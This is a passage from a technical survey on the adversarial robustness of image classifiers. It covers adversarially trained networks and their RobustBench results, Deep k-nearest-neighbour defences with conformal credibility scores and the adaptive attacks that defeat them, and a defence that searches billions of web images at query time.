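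AutoAttack can still overrate a defence that meets the rules, so RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. One example is *MeanSparse* (2024), an addition to networks that have already had adversarial training. Whenever one of the network's internal values is close to its average over the training set, MeanSparse replaces it with that average, so that an attacker cannot exploit small variations. This raised the AutoAttack score of the leading CIFAR-10 network from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent. But replacing a range of values with a constant also removes the gradient there. When evaluators substituted a smooth function for this operation while computing gradients, accuracy fell to 73.10 per cent, below that of the network without MeanSparse. On another network, MeanSparse raised the score from 71.07 to 72.08 per cent, but the same substitution lowered it to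 68.94.

### Current results

In 2017, the best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3 per cent clean accuracy and 45.8 per cent robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71 per cent robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Their network was still first on RobustBench in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists it as first. But the leaderboard is no longer a complete record. Its newest model dates from 2024, as Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench*.

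The highest CIFAR-10 figure appears to come from outside the leaderboard, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025). They trained a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and learns how they relate. Most earlier leaders were WideResNets, which slide filters across the picture.

| Dataset and limit | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Source |
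|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 (transformer) | about 300 million | 95.76% | 74.97% | Wu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | about 365 million | 93.68% | 73.71% | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 93.11% | 71.59% | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g/14 (transformer) | 1,013 million | 83.9% | 71.0% | Wang and colleagues |
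| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | about 197 million | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L (transformer) | 197 million | 78.9% | 59.6% | Wang and colleagues |

The perturbation limit for ImageNet is half that for CIFAR-10, so the two sets of figures don't show that ImageNet is nearly as easy to defend. Small differences on ImageNet also mean little, because evaluators attack only a sample of its test pictures. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report 62.3 per cent for a Swin-L on 1,000 pictures, compared with 59.6 per cent on the 5,000 that Wang and colleagues used.

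### Why larger networks and more data help

An ordinary classifier has to put each training picture on the correct side of the boundary between classes, while a robust one has to do the same for every permitted alteration of that picture. This generally takes a more complicated boundary and so a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some assigned every picture to the same class, although the same networks learned successfully under ordinary training.

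Larger networks also need more data. A network can learn to resist attacks on its training pictures without resisting attacks on new ones. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so researchers generate more with diffusion models. On RobustBench, the best WideResNet-70-16 trained without additional pictures is from 2022 and has a robust accuracy of 57.6 per cent. Another network with that architecture reached 70.7 per cent in 2023 with 50 million synthetic pictures. The training methods also differed, so the extra pictures may not explain the whole improvement.

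Wu and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, varying only the share of synthetic images. A medium-sized transformer trained only on real images reached 77.2 per cent clean accuracy and 56.9 per cent robust accuracy under PGD. When 90 per cent of the training images were synthetic, these figures rose to 94.4 and 73.8 per cent. Transformers overfit small datasets more than WideResNets do, so other networks probably benefit less.

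Bartoldson and colleagues turned such observations into a formula. For a network with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ synthetic pictures of perfect quality, they model the loss as

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here, $A$, $B$, $E$ and the exponents are constants fitted to dozens of training runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ does not. The fit suggested that the network and dataset should grow at about the same rate, and that the previous leader was too large for its dataset. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, beat the previous leader, which had 267 million parameters, by about one percentage point. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained their largest network on 300 million synthetic images.

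The formula also predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90 per cent. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over $10^{21}$ for their best network. This extrapolation spans nine orders of magnitude and is very uncertain, but CIFAR-10 results since 2024 are consistent with slow progress. Wu and colleagues gained 1.3 points over Bartoldson and colleagues by changing the architecture and training for much longer. Their large transformer scored 72.17 per cent after the equivalent of 2,000 passes through CIFAR-10, and 74.97 per cent after 10,000. At the speed they report, the longer run would take nearly two days on a large block of Google's training chips.

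*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal features as an additional training signal and reports gains in clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet.

Scale has brought larger gains on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues added a web collection of about 1.3 billion captioned images and trained a network of a billion parameters. They used about 12 times as much computation as the previous record holder and improved on its robust accuracy by 11.4 points. In their smaller experiments, increasing the network's size helped more when they also added data. Replacing a large transformer with a huge one raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points with standard ImageNet alone, but by 2.2 points when they added a collection about ten times as large as ImageNet. *Double Visual Defense* (2025)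 has since applied adversarial training at a similar scale to models that combine images and text.

### What a larger network costs per query

The best results come from larger networks, which need more computation per query. A WideResNet-70-16 needs 38.8 billion operations to classify a CIFAR-10 picture. If each operation is a multiply-add, that equals nearly ten ResNet-50 passes, or an exact search over about 150 million 256-dimensional vectors. The medium-sized transformer of Wu and colleagues has slightly higher robust accuracy and needs 21.9 billion operations.

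The billion-parameter ImageNet network needs far more computation per query. Its last training stage uses images of 336 by 336 pixels, each cut into 576 patches, and the network uses nearly every weight once per patch. If it answers queries at that resolution, each query takes at least 580 billion multiply-adds, about as many as 145 ResNet-50 passes or an exact search over more than two billion vectors.

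Larger networks also need more memory. At 4 bytes per parameter, the WideResNet-94-16 occupies about 1.5 GB, whereas the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images take up 154 MB uncompressed. An instance-based defence could therefore store the whole training set in about a tenth of the space. The parametric defence uses less memory only when the training set is large relative to the network.

Engineers can reduce the computation each query needs by using a smaller network and doing more computation in training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the size that minimises training computation can reach the same loss with about 10 per cent more of it. The extra training is worthwhile for a classifier that handles many queries.

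### Accuracy lost, and attacks that still work

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared 184 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture. On average, the robust networks were less accurate by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. The latest networks lose less accuracy. The best robust CIFAR-10 transformer has a clean accuracy of 95.8 per cent, against a record of 99.5 per cent for ordinary networks. On ImageNet the corresponding figures are 83.9 and 91.0 per cent. Differences in architecture and training data account for part of these gaps.

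The losses under attack remain larger. An attacker who stays within the limit can reduce the accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 network by 21 points and that of the best ImageNet network by 13. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of Wu and colleagues' best network falls from 82.5 to 44.1 per cent.

Part of the shortfall comes from the test itself, because a change of 8/255 can sometimes turn a small, blurry picture of one thing into a picture of another. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network got wrong and judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Leaving those out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent. The judges were three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4, so the exact number is uncertain.

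Networks also resist the kind of change they were trained on better than other kinds. Wang and colleagues took networks trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and tested them against $\ell_2$ attacks with a limit of 2 and $\ell_1$ attacks, where the sum of the absolute changes was limited to 75. An earlier network, Swin-B, scored 56.2 per cent against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 47.9 per cent against $\ell_2$ and 23.9 per cent against $\ell_1$. The billion-parameter network scored 71.0, 70.4 and 46.7 per cent. Scale helped against attacks absent from training, though the larger network still misclassified more than half of the pictures under $\ell_1$ attack. The limits are not equally demanding, so the drop from one norm to another partly reflects the evaluators' choice of limits.

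Robustness to small changes doesn't give a network human-like categories either. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network agreed with people about half the time. The average had to be 50 per cent, because every choice agreed with one network and disagreed with the other. The results for 17 other robust networks are more informative: they matched people's choices 67 per cent of the time, while people matched one another 81 per cent of the time. An attacker who can make new pictures, instead of slightly altering existing ones, has plenty of errors to exploit.

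### Why the figures are relatively reliable

The main reason to trust these results is that an adversarially trained network is an ordinary network with a usable gradient, so standard attacks apply directly, and researchers have been running them for years. The 2017 method still has a robust accuracy of 44.0 per cent on RobustBench, close to the 45.8 per cent that Mądry and colleagues first reported. For 11 other networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, RobustBench lists results from AutoAttack combined with a further attack, and adding that attack lowered accuracy by at most 0.13 points. Several defences of other kinds from 2019 and 2020 have robust accuracies below 2 per cent in the same table.

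The large corrections tend to involve networks with something added, such as MeanSparse. Adding a component based on differential equations raised another network's AutoAttack score to 71.3 per cent, but adversarial examples computed on the original network reduced it to 64.2 per cent. However, *Auto-ART* notes that TRADES, a widely used version of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy, can itself mask gradients under some settings.

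Every attack-based score is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Proofs can supply a lower bound, but networks trained to make proofs possible are much less accurate. One small network on the leaderboard, with a clean accuracy of 44.7 per cent, has a proven robust accuracy of 32.2 per cent at 8/255. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.6 per cent, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points.

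## Deep k-nearest neighbours

Deep k-nearest neighbours (Deep kNN), which Papernot and McDaniel proposed in 2018, leaves a network's weights unchanged, unlike adversarial training. A network computes its answer in layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. At every layer, Deep kNN finds the training examples whose outputs are closest to the input's and compares their labels. Suppose an attacker alters a handwritten 6 so that the network labels it "5". The picture still resembles other 6s, but the last layer's output resembles the outputs for 5s. At some layer in between, the nearest training examples must change from 6s to 5s, and Deep kNN looks for this change.

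### How neighbours become a credibility score

Before the system can answer queries, the engineer prepares it as follows:

- Train the network in the usual way. Run every training picture through it, and store each layer's output with the picture's label.
- Set aside some labelled pictures that played no part in training. This calibration set had 750 pictures for MNIST and for SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and 850 for GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign).
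- For each calibration picture, find the nearest stored examples at every layer, count those whose label differs from the picture's true label, and keep the count.

For each query, the system then does the following:

- Run the picture through the network. At each layer, use locality-sensitive hashing to find the k = 75 stored examples whose outputs point in the most similar direction (cosine similarity).
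- For each candidate label, count the neighbours across all layers that have a different label.
- Compute the share of calibration counts that are at least as large. This share is the candidate's p-value.
- Output the candidate with the largest p-value.

In symbols, the count for input $x$ and candidate label $j$, and the p-value, are

$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda=1}^{l}\left|\{i\in\Omega_\lambda(x):i\neq j\}\right|,\qquad p_j(x)=\frac{\left|\{a\in A:a\geq\alpha(x,j)\}\right|}{|A|}$$

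where $\Omega_\lambda(x)$ holds the labels of the neighbours at layer $\lambda$ and $A$ holds the calibration counts. The largest p-value is the prediction's credibility. Its confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value.

The MNIST network has four layers, so a query has 4 × 75 = 300 neighbours. Suppose 270 of them are 6s and 30 are 5s. The number of neighbours with a different label is then 30 for "6", 270 for "5" and 300 for every other digit. If 90 of the 750 calibration counts are at least 30, the p-value of "6" is 90/750 = 0.12. If three are at least 270, the p-value of "5" is 3/750 = 0.004, and the p-values of the remaining eight digits are no higher. The system outputs "6" with a credibility of 0.12, which is the highest p-value, and a confidence of 0.996, which is one minus the second highest.

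Confidence is high because the training data give hardly any support to the other digits. Credibility is low because "6" is also poorly supported by the standards of ordinary digits. Nine-tenths of the neighbours agree, whereas most unaltered MNIST digits have almost unanimous neighbours. In Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 study of these scores, even 98 per cent agreement corresponded to a credibility of only about 0.275. If an attack left only 6s around the picture in the first two layers and only 5s in the last two, both candidates would have a count of 150, and the credibility would be close to zero.

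The scores come from conformal prediction, a method for measuring the reliability of each prediction a classifier makes. In *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, Gammerman and Vovk (2008) describe a handwritten 6 that their classifier labelled a 4, with 98.9 per cent confidence but only 1.4 per cent credibility. They interpret low credibility as a sign that the input is unlike the training data, such as a letter given to a classifier trained on digits.

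Conformal prediction guarantees that if a query comes from the same distribution as the calibration data, the p-value of its true label is 0.1 or below at most about a tenth of the time. An operator who rejects every input with a credibility below 0.1 therefore loses at most about a tenth of ordinary inputs. *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* assumes independent draws from one distribution, and *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) assumes only that calibration and test data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Adversarial examples violate both assumptions because they do not come from the calibration distribution. The theory therefore limits false alarms but does not predict how many attacks the score will catch.

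### The first evaluation

Papernot and McDaniel tested Deep kNN on unaltered images and against three attacks designed for ordinary networks. The one-step attack moves every pixel once in the direction that raises the loss. The iterated attack takes many smaller steps, much like PGD. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that alters the network's label.

| Dataset | Classifier | Unaltered | One-step | Iterated | Carlini–Wagner |
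|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Network alone | 99.2% | 27.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| MNIST | Deep kNN | 99.1% | 54.9% | 16.8% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | Network alone | 90.6% | 9.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| SVHN | Deep kNN | 90.9% | 28.6% | 17.9% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | Network alone | 93.4% | 12.3% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| GTSRB | Deep kNN | 93.6% | 22.3% | 13.6% | 74.5% |

Deep kNN hardly changed clean accuracy, and it recovered most of the labels that the Carlini–Wagner attack had changed. That attack stops soon after the network's label flips, which tends to leave many neighbours in the right class. The iterated attack continues past that point, and Deep kNN still misclassified more than four in five of the resulting pictures. Papernot and McDaniel replied that these errors can be detected by their low credibility, which was below 50 per cent for most of the adversarial examples. Credibility was also low for harmless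 but unfamiliar inputs. It averaged 6 per cent when the MNIST system was given pictures of letters, whereas the network's own probability for its chosen label averaged 33 per cent.

Papernot and McDaniel also designed an adaptive attack for an attacker who has the training set. For each picture, the attacker picks a guide, the picture from another class with the most similar first-layer output. The attacker then alters the original, within an $\ell_\infty$ limit, to bring its first-layer output as close as possible to the guide's. If the first-layer outputs match, the later layers' outputs should match too, and so should the neighbours. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the attack succeeded on 19.6 per cent of MNIST pictures at a limit of 0.3 and on 70.0 per cent of SVHN pictures at 0.1. They observed that many successful alterations made the picture ambiguous or drew the wrong digit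 into it, and concluded that an attacker often has to change what a picture shows.

The first table gives a reason to doubt this conclusion. On MNIST, the iterated attack had a smaller limit than the adaptive attack, at 0.25, and was not designed to beat Deep kNN, yet it reduced the system's accuracy to 16.8 per cent. On SVHN, it did more damage than the adaptive attack with half the limit. An attacker who knows about a defence can ignore that knowledge, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as well as one aimed at the bare network. This adaptive attack did much worse, so its failures on MNIST are not evidence that Deep kNN is robust.

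### The sigmoid attack

Sitawarin and Wagner built a stronger attack in 2019. It gets around the vote's lack of a gradient by smoothing the rule for which stored examples count. In kNN, an example votes only if its distance from the query is below a cut-off. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced this hard cut-off with a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. To make a picture $x$ look like another class, the attacker solves

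$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{\lambda=1}^{l}\sigma\left(\lVert f_\lambda(x_i)-f_\lambda(x+\delta)\rVert_2-\eta_\lambda\right),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4t}}$$

where $f_\lambda$ is the output of layer $\lambda$. The $x_i$ are 75 training pictures from the target class, those whose first-layer outputs are closest to the original picture's. The cut-off $\eta_\lambda$ is a typical distance from a training example to its 75th neighbour at that layer. Sitawarin and Wagner computed it once, because finding the true cut-off at every step would require a new search each time.

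Each term is near 1 when a guide picture is well outside the cut-off and near 0 when it is well inside. The sigmoid's slope is 1 at the cut-off, 0.42 at half a unit beyond it and 0.07 at one unit beyond. The guide pictures close to gaining a vote therefore mainly drive gradient descent, while those already well inside the cut-off or far outside it have little effect.

They rebuilt Deep kNN for MNIST with the original architecture and k = 75, and reran Papernot and McDaniel's first-layer attack. In the table below, the last two columns are averages over successful adversarial examples, except in the first row.

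| Attack | Accuracy left | Mean $\ell_2$ change | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | none | 0.66 |
| Straight towards another class's average | 13.1% | 4.41 | 0.02 |
| First-layer attack, $\ell_\infty$ limit 0.2 | 88.9% | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| First-layer attack, $\ell_2$ change of about 3.5 | 50.0% | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| Sigmoid attack, $\ell_\infty$ limit 0.2 | 17.4% | 3.48 | 0.10 |
| Sigmoid attack, smallest $\ell_2$ change | 0.0% | 2.16 | 0.05 |
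| Sigmoid attack, $\ell_2$ change of about 3.5 | 0.6% | 3.38 | 0.38 |

At the same $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.2, accuracy was 88.9 per cent under the first-layer attack and 17.4 per cent under the sigmoid attack. At 0.3, the limit in the original MNIST evaluation, the sigmoid attack reduced accuracy to zero. Its $\ell_\infty$ changes usually spread over the whole picture without noticeably altering the digit, but some of its $\ell_2$ changes made digits ambiguous. Sitawarin and Wagner published a stronger attack in 2020 that needs even smaller $\ell_2$ changes.

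The first-layer attack fails so often because it is designed to reproduce one guide picture's features at the layer where they are hardest to change, which is more than an attacker needs. Deep kNN adds together the votes from all layers, so an attacker only needs enough wrong-class neighbours in total and can succeed even if most first-layer neighbours are from the correct class. Papernot and McDaniel had instead expected that an attacker would have to match the training data at every layer. In an example from Sitawarin and Wagner, most first-layer neighbours of the altered 6 are still 6s, while almost all last-layer neighbours are 5s.

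In *AdvKNN*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) obtained gradients in a second way, by attaching a small trainable block to one of the network's layers and training it to reproduce the kNN vote. They also trained the block on the share of the 75 neighbours in each class, which shows how close a vote is, because a block trained only on the winning labels would have ended up much like the network's ordinary output layer. The attacker then runs a standard attack through the block, which has a gradient everywhere.

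With Papernot and McDaniel's settings, the iterated attack through this block reduced Deep kNN's accuracy to 6.0 per cent on MNIST, compared with 16.8 per cent when aimed at the network alone. On SVHN it left 10.2 per cent instead of 17.9, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, 12.9 instead of 16.3. Imitating the vote therefore strengthened the attack only modestly, because attacking the network alone had already caused most of the loss in accuracy. The MNIST limit of 0.25 falls between the sigmoid attack's limits of 0.2 and 0.3, so comparing the two methods' accuracy figures does not establish which is stronger.

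### Rejecting inputs with low credibility

Deep kNN can still detect many of the sigmoid attack's adversarial examples by their low credibility, but many others go undetected. Most had a credibility below 0.1, whereas about 55 per cent of unaltered digits scored above 0.9. When Sitawarin and Wagner tested a threshold of 0.1, clean accuracy fell from 98.8 to 91.15 per cent, a loss of about one digit in 13 on a dataset where simple classifiers rarely err. The threshold still let through 28 per cent of the adversarial examples at a limit of 0.2 and 43 per cent at 0.3. Based on these rates and the accuracy figures, an attacker could get a wrong answer accepted for roughly 23 per cent of all test digits at 0.2 and 43 per cent at 0.3.

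The loss in clean accuracy follows from the design. Under the conformal guarantee, a threshold of 0.1 can reject up to about a tenth of ordinary inputs, which is close to the measured loss of 7.7 percentage points. A threshold of 0.5 can reject up to half. When Li and colleagues used that threshold on MNIST, it rejected 47.5 per cent of clean digits and caught 71 per cent of their adversarial examples. Lowering the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

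Sitawarin and Wagner expected thresholds to be even less attractive on SVHN and GTSRB, where more unaltered pictures have low credibility. But the guarantee holds on any dataset, so a threshold of 0.1 should not reject many more clean pictures there than on MNIST. Missed attacks are the more likely problem. Where ordinary pictures have mixed neighbours, the calibration counts are higher, so an adversarial example with the same number of disagreeing neighbours has a higher credibility.

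The sigmoid attack was not designed to raise credibility, so these detection rates probably overstate the defence's strength. An attacker might do better by making larger changes. When Sitawarin and Wagner let the attack's $\ell_2$ change grow from about 2.2 to 3.4, mean credibility rose from 0.05 to 0.38. Li and colleagues reached a mean credibility of 0.46 with an average change of 3.0.

Some evidence favours the defence. In 2020 Sitawarin and Wagner modified their stronger attack to keep an altered digit only if at least 98 per cent of its neighbours came from the wrong class. The average $\ell_2$ change was then 3.4, which was clearly visible and introduced features of the wrong digit. When all the neighbours had to come from the wrong class, the average was 4.0. They judged credibility a potentially good filter for $\ell_2$ attacks on MNIST, but warned that a better attack might prove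 otherwise. The warning is reasonable, because the experiment changed only which altered digits were kept and did not rewrite the attack's objective to reward credibility. Filtering by credibility means an undetected attack on MNIST needs a larger change, but nobody has established how much larger.

### Larger pictures and adversarially trained features

The original experiments used digits and traffic signs. *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors* (Wang, Chen and Hero, 2021) tested Deep kNN on CIFAR-10, using two of the five convolutional blocks of the VGG16 network. Accuracy on clean images was 91.8 per cent. Ten steps of PGD at 8/255, aimed at the network and not adapted to the neighbour search, reduced accuracy to 0.06 per cent, the same as for the undefended network. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture had 31.6 per cent accuracy under attack.

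With kNN applied to one layer at a time, clean accuracy rose with depth while accuracy under attack fell sharply. This is a serious problem for Deep kNN, which depends on early layers that are both accurate and hard to fool. The early layers of the MNIST network come close enough to this, because even kNN on raw pixels labels most digits correctly. But on CIFAR-10, the features in the early layers do not separate the classes well.

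Engineers can instead run Deep kNN on an adversarially trained network, whose features are harder for an attacker to change. Wang and colleagues did this and added an adversarial copy of every training picture to the store, which doubles its size. At each layer they took one vote among the original examples and one among the adversarial copies, and gave more weight to the vote with the closer neighbours. The system's accuracy was 78.4 per cent on clean pictures and 50.5 per cent under PGD. Without the adversarial copies the figures were 79.9 and 46.7 per cent, so most of the robustness came from the adversarially trained network.

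Comparing the 50.5 per cent with the adversarially trained network's own 31.6 is unfair, because PGD followed the gradient of the network's output and so attacked the network directly but the neighbour vote only indirectly. The attack in *ASK* removes part of the neighbour vote's advantage. For each class, the attacker finds the stored examples nearest to the picture, then uses gradient steps to reduce the picture's average similarity to those of the right class relative to all the others. This method considers every class throughout, whereas the sigmoid attack chooses one target class at the start. It also ran about 20 times faster than the sigmoid attack and AdvKNN.

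*ASK* compares the three attacks on Deep kNN over an adversarially trained VGG16, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The sigmoid attack left 54.9 per cent accuracy, AdvKNN left 54.1 and the new attack left 41.0. An evaluator who used only the first two could have taken their agreement as a sign that the figure was right. Hiding the search details helped the defender only a little. When Deep kNN used a single block, an attacker who targeted both likely blocks came within four percentage points of one who knew the right block. An attacker who assumed k = 15 when the system used 75 left 46.8 per cent accuracy, about six points more than one who assumed the right value.

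The remaining 41.0 per cent accuracy is above the 31.7 per cent for the same network's own output under PGD. This is the best evidence here that a neighbour vote can add robustness, but it is weak for three reasons. PGD is a mature attack on networks, whereas attacks on neighbour votes were still improving by 13 points at a time. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, moving from the adversarially trained network's output to its neighbours lowered clean accuracy by nearly six points. The network was also modest, trained at a perturbation limit of 4/255 and tested at 8/255.

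Adversarial training can also target the neighbour search. *ASK* adds its attack to the training loop so that the network learns features whose neighbours are harder to change. This raised Deep kNN's accuracy from 41.0 to 45.9 per cent, but it raised the accuracy of the network's own output more, from 31.7 to 40.4 per cent, so Deep kNN's lead shrank from 9.3 to 5.5 points. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Deep kNN gained only 1.3 points.

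A more recent proposal also compares features layer by layer, but without storing the training examples' features. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) records a picture's features at successive layers as a path and compares it with the typical path for each class. Because the number of class paths is fixed, the defence is parametric. Without adversarial training, it reached 82.8 per cent accuracy on clean pictures and 44.2 per cent under attack on a small ResNet. An adversarially trained network reached 77.6 and 52.9 per cent. Deep kNN's history suggests that attacks aimed at the paths could lower the 44.2 per cent.

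### Explanation by example

The stored examples can also show a person which training data resemble the query, and this use doesn't depend on robustness. Papernot and McDaniel examined a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which an ImageNet network labels "basketball". Earlier researchers had used this error as an example of racial bias. The ten nearest training pictures in the predicted class, judged by the last hidden layer, showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball of similar colour in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the ball, the label changed to "racket" and the neighbours were white tennis players, dressed in white on green lawns. They suggested that the ball had contributed to the original error, possibly alongside skin colour. The change of label supports this better than the neighbours do, because the search covered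 only the predicted class and would have found basketball players in any case.

The neighbours can also reveal labelling errors in the data. Papernot and McDaniel looked for test pictures where Deep kNN disagreed with the dataset's label and gave its own label high credibility. In MNIST and SVHN they found some digits that were plainly mislabelled and others that were ambiguous, such as a 5 that the writer seemed to have corrected into a 0. They found no mislabelled traffic signs. This use involves no attacker and requires no guarantee, since a person can check the short list of disagreements.

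Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) found in *Won't you see my neighbor?* that seeing a picture's nearest neighbours in an image classifier's feature space helped people predict whether the classifier would label the picture correctly. But there were signs that the neighbours also influenced how people themselves classified the picture, which would be a drawback for someone whose job is to catch the classifier's mistakes. *PCNN* (2023) proposes showing one neighbour from each of several likely classes instead of several from the top class, so that the person also sees evidence for the alternatives.

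Researchers still use neighbours in this way. But Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation*, point out that here too, searching many layers adds computation and high-dimensional features make distances less reliable. Their alternative avoids choosing a layer or a distance measure, but it fine-tunes the network for each query and then runs the stored pictures through it, so it is practical only for occasional explanations.

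An attack can make the explanations misleading. In Sitawarin and Wagner's example, a person who saw only the last layer's neighbours for an altered 6 would see a row of 5s, which would seem to confirm that the image was a 5. The first layer's neighbours were mostly 6s, which would reveal the attack. A reviewer therefore needs to see neighbours from several layers, even though the last layer's features usually give the most sensible matches for ordinary pictures.

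## Searching billions of web images at query time

Deep kNN searches the network's own training set. Dubey and colleagues instead searched up to 50 billion images from the web. Their system also does not use the network's prediction for the query. It classifies only the stored images that most resemble the query, on the assumption that an attacker has altered the query but not the stored images.

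### From query to answer

To prepare the store, the engineer runs every picture through a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The system keeps a feature vector from one of the late layers and the network's probabilities for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Nobody has to label the pictures. For each query, the system then does the following:

- Compute the query's feature vector and find the 50 stored vectors closest to it in straight-line distance.
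- Look up the stored probabilities of those 50 pictures.
- Average them, giving more weight to pictures that the network classified confidently, and output the class with the highest average.

The best weighting rule gives a neighbour the weight

$$w=\sum_{m=2}^{21}(\hat{s}_1-\hat{s}_m)^3$$

where $\hat{s}_m$ is the m-th largest of its class probabilities. Suppose the network gives one neighbour a top probability of 0.9 and another a top probability of 0.3, with the rest spread evenly over the other classes. Their weights are about 14.6 and 0.54, so the confident neighbour counts 27 times as much. The rule is useful because a web collection contains many pictures that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, and the network's probabilities for those are usually spread out. With a billion web pictures, the rule raised accuracy under attack from 41.5 to 46.2 per cent. With the ImageNet training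 set as the store, it made almost no difference, probably because every picture there belongs to one of the classes.

### Whether attacks move a picture off the manifold

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and almost every combination of values looks like noise. Real photographs occupy a thin surface, called the image manifold, within the space of all combinations. Dubey and colleagues assume that an attack pushes a picture off the manifold, since no physical process could have produced the altered version. If so, replacing the picture with the nearest real photographs should remove the alteration.

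The evidence for this premise is mixed. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, and *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists other work that reached the same conclusion. But attacks can also succeed without leaving it. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) uses artificial data whose manifold is known exactly, because every point lies on a sphere. Its attack returns the altered point to the sphere after each step, so the point still belongs to its class, and the attack can still find errors. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), attacks that stayed approximately on the manifold succeeded more often than attacks that left it. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) notes that such tests rely on approximations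 for real photographs, because nobody knows exactly where their manifold lies, and that defences based on the premise have a poor record.

Even if the premise is true, the defence can fail because the system finds neighbours by comparing features rather than pixels. An altered picture's pixels may be unlike any photograph's, while its features are typical of the wrong class. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) found on ImageNet that the features of most adversarial images were closer to those of real images in the attacker's target class than the original and target classes were to each other on average. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval* (2020) describes an attack that exploits the same weakness in image search, for example by altering a picture of a flower so that the search returns pictures of the Eiffel Tower.

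### Results against attackers who ignore the search

Dubey and colleagues first tested the defence with ten steps of PGD aimed at an ordinary network. They limited the $\ell_2$ norm of the change to 6 per cent of the $\ell_2$ norm of the picture (a normalised $\ell_2$ distance of 0.06). For a picture of medium brightness, this is about the same as changing every colour value by 8 steps out of 255. In the grey-box test, the attacker computed the changes on the same ResNet-50 that the defence uses, and in the black-box test, on a smaller network, ResNet-18.

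| Store | Clean accuracy | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50 alone) | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| 1.3 million ImageNet training pictures | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
| 100 million Flickr pictures | 61.3% | 30.9% | 39.5% |
| 1 billion pictures matched to the task | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| 50 billion unselected pictures | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |

With the billion matched pictures, the system kept about two-thirds of its clean accuracy in the grey-box test, while the undefended network lost nearly all of its own. The defence lowered clean accuracy by eight points and required about a terabyte of storage.

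But neither attack was adaptive, because both ignored the neighbour search, even though the grey-box attacker had access to the network. Other defences did about as well in the same comparison. Averaging the network's predictions over several crops of the picture reached 45.6 per cent in the grey-box test, almost as much as the billion-picture store, without needing a store. Image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean ones, had the best black-box result, at 61.8 per cent. Both methods come from one earlier paper. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that Athalye and colleagues had already circumvented that paper's defences.

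A ten-step attack is also short. Dubey and colleagues took the step count from the evaluation of adversarial logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training. Wiyatno and colleagues report that other researchers later defeated that defence by running PGD for more steps.

### Store size, selection and layer

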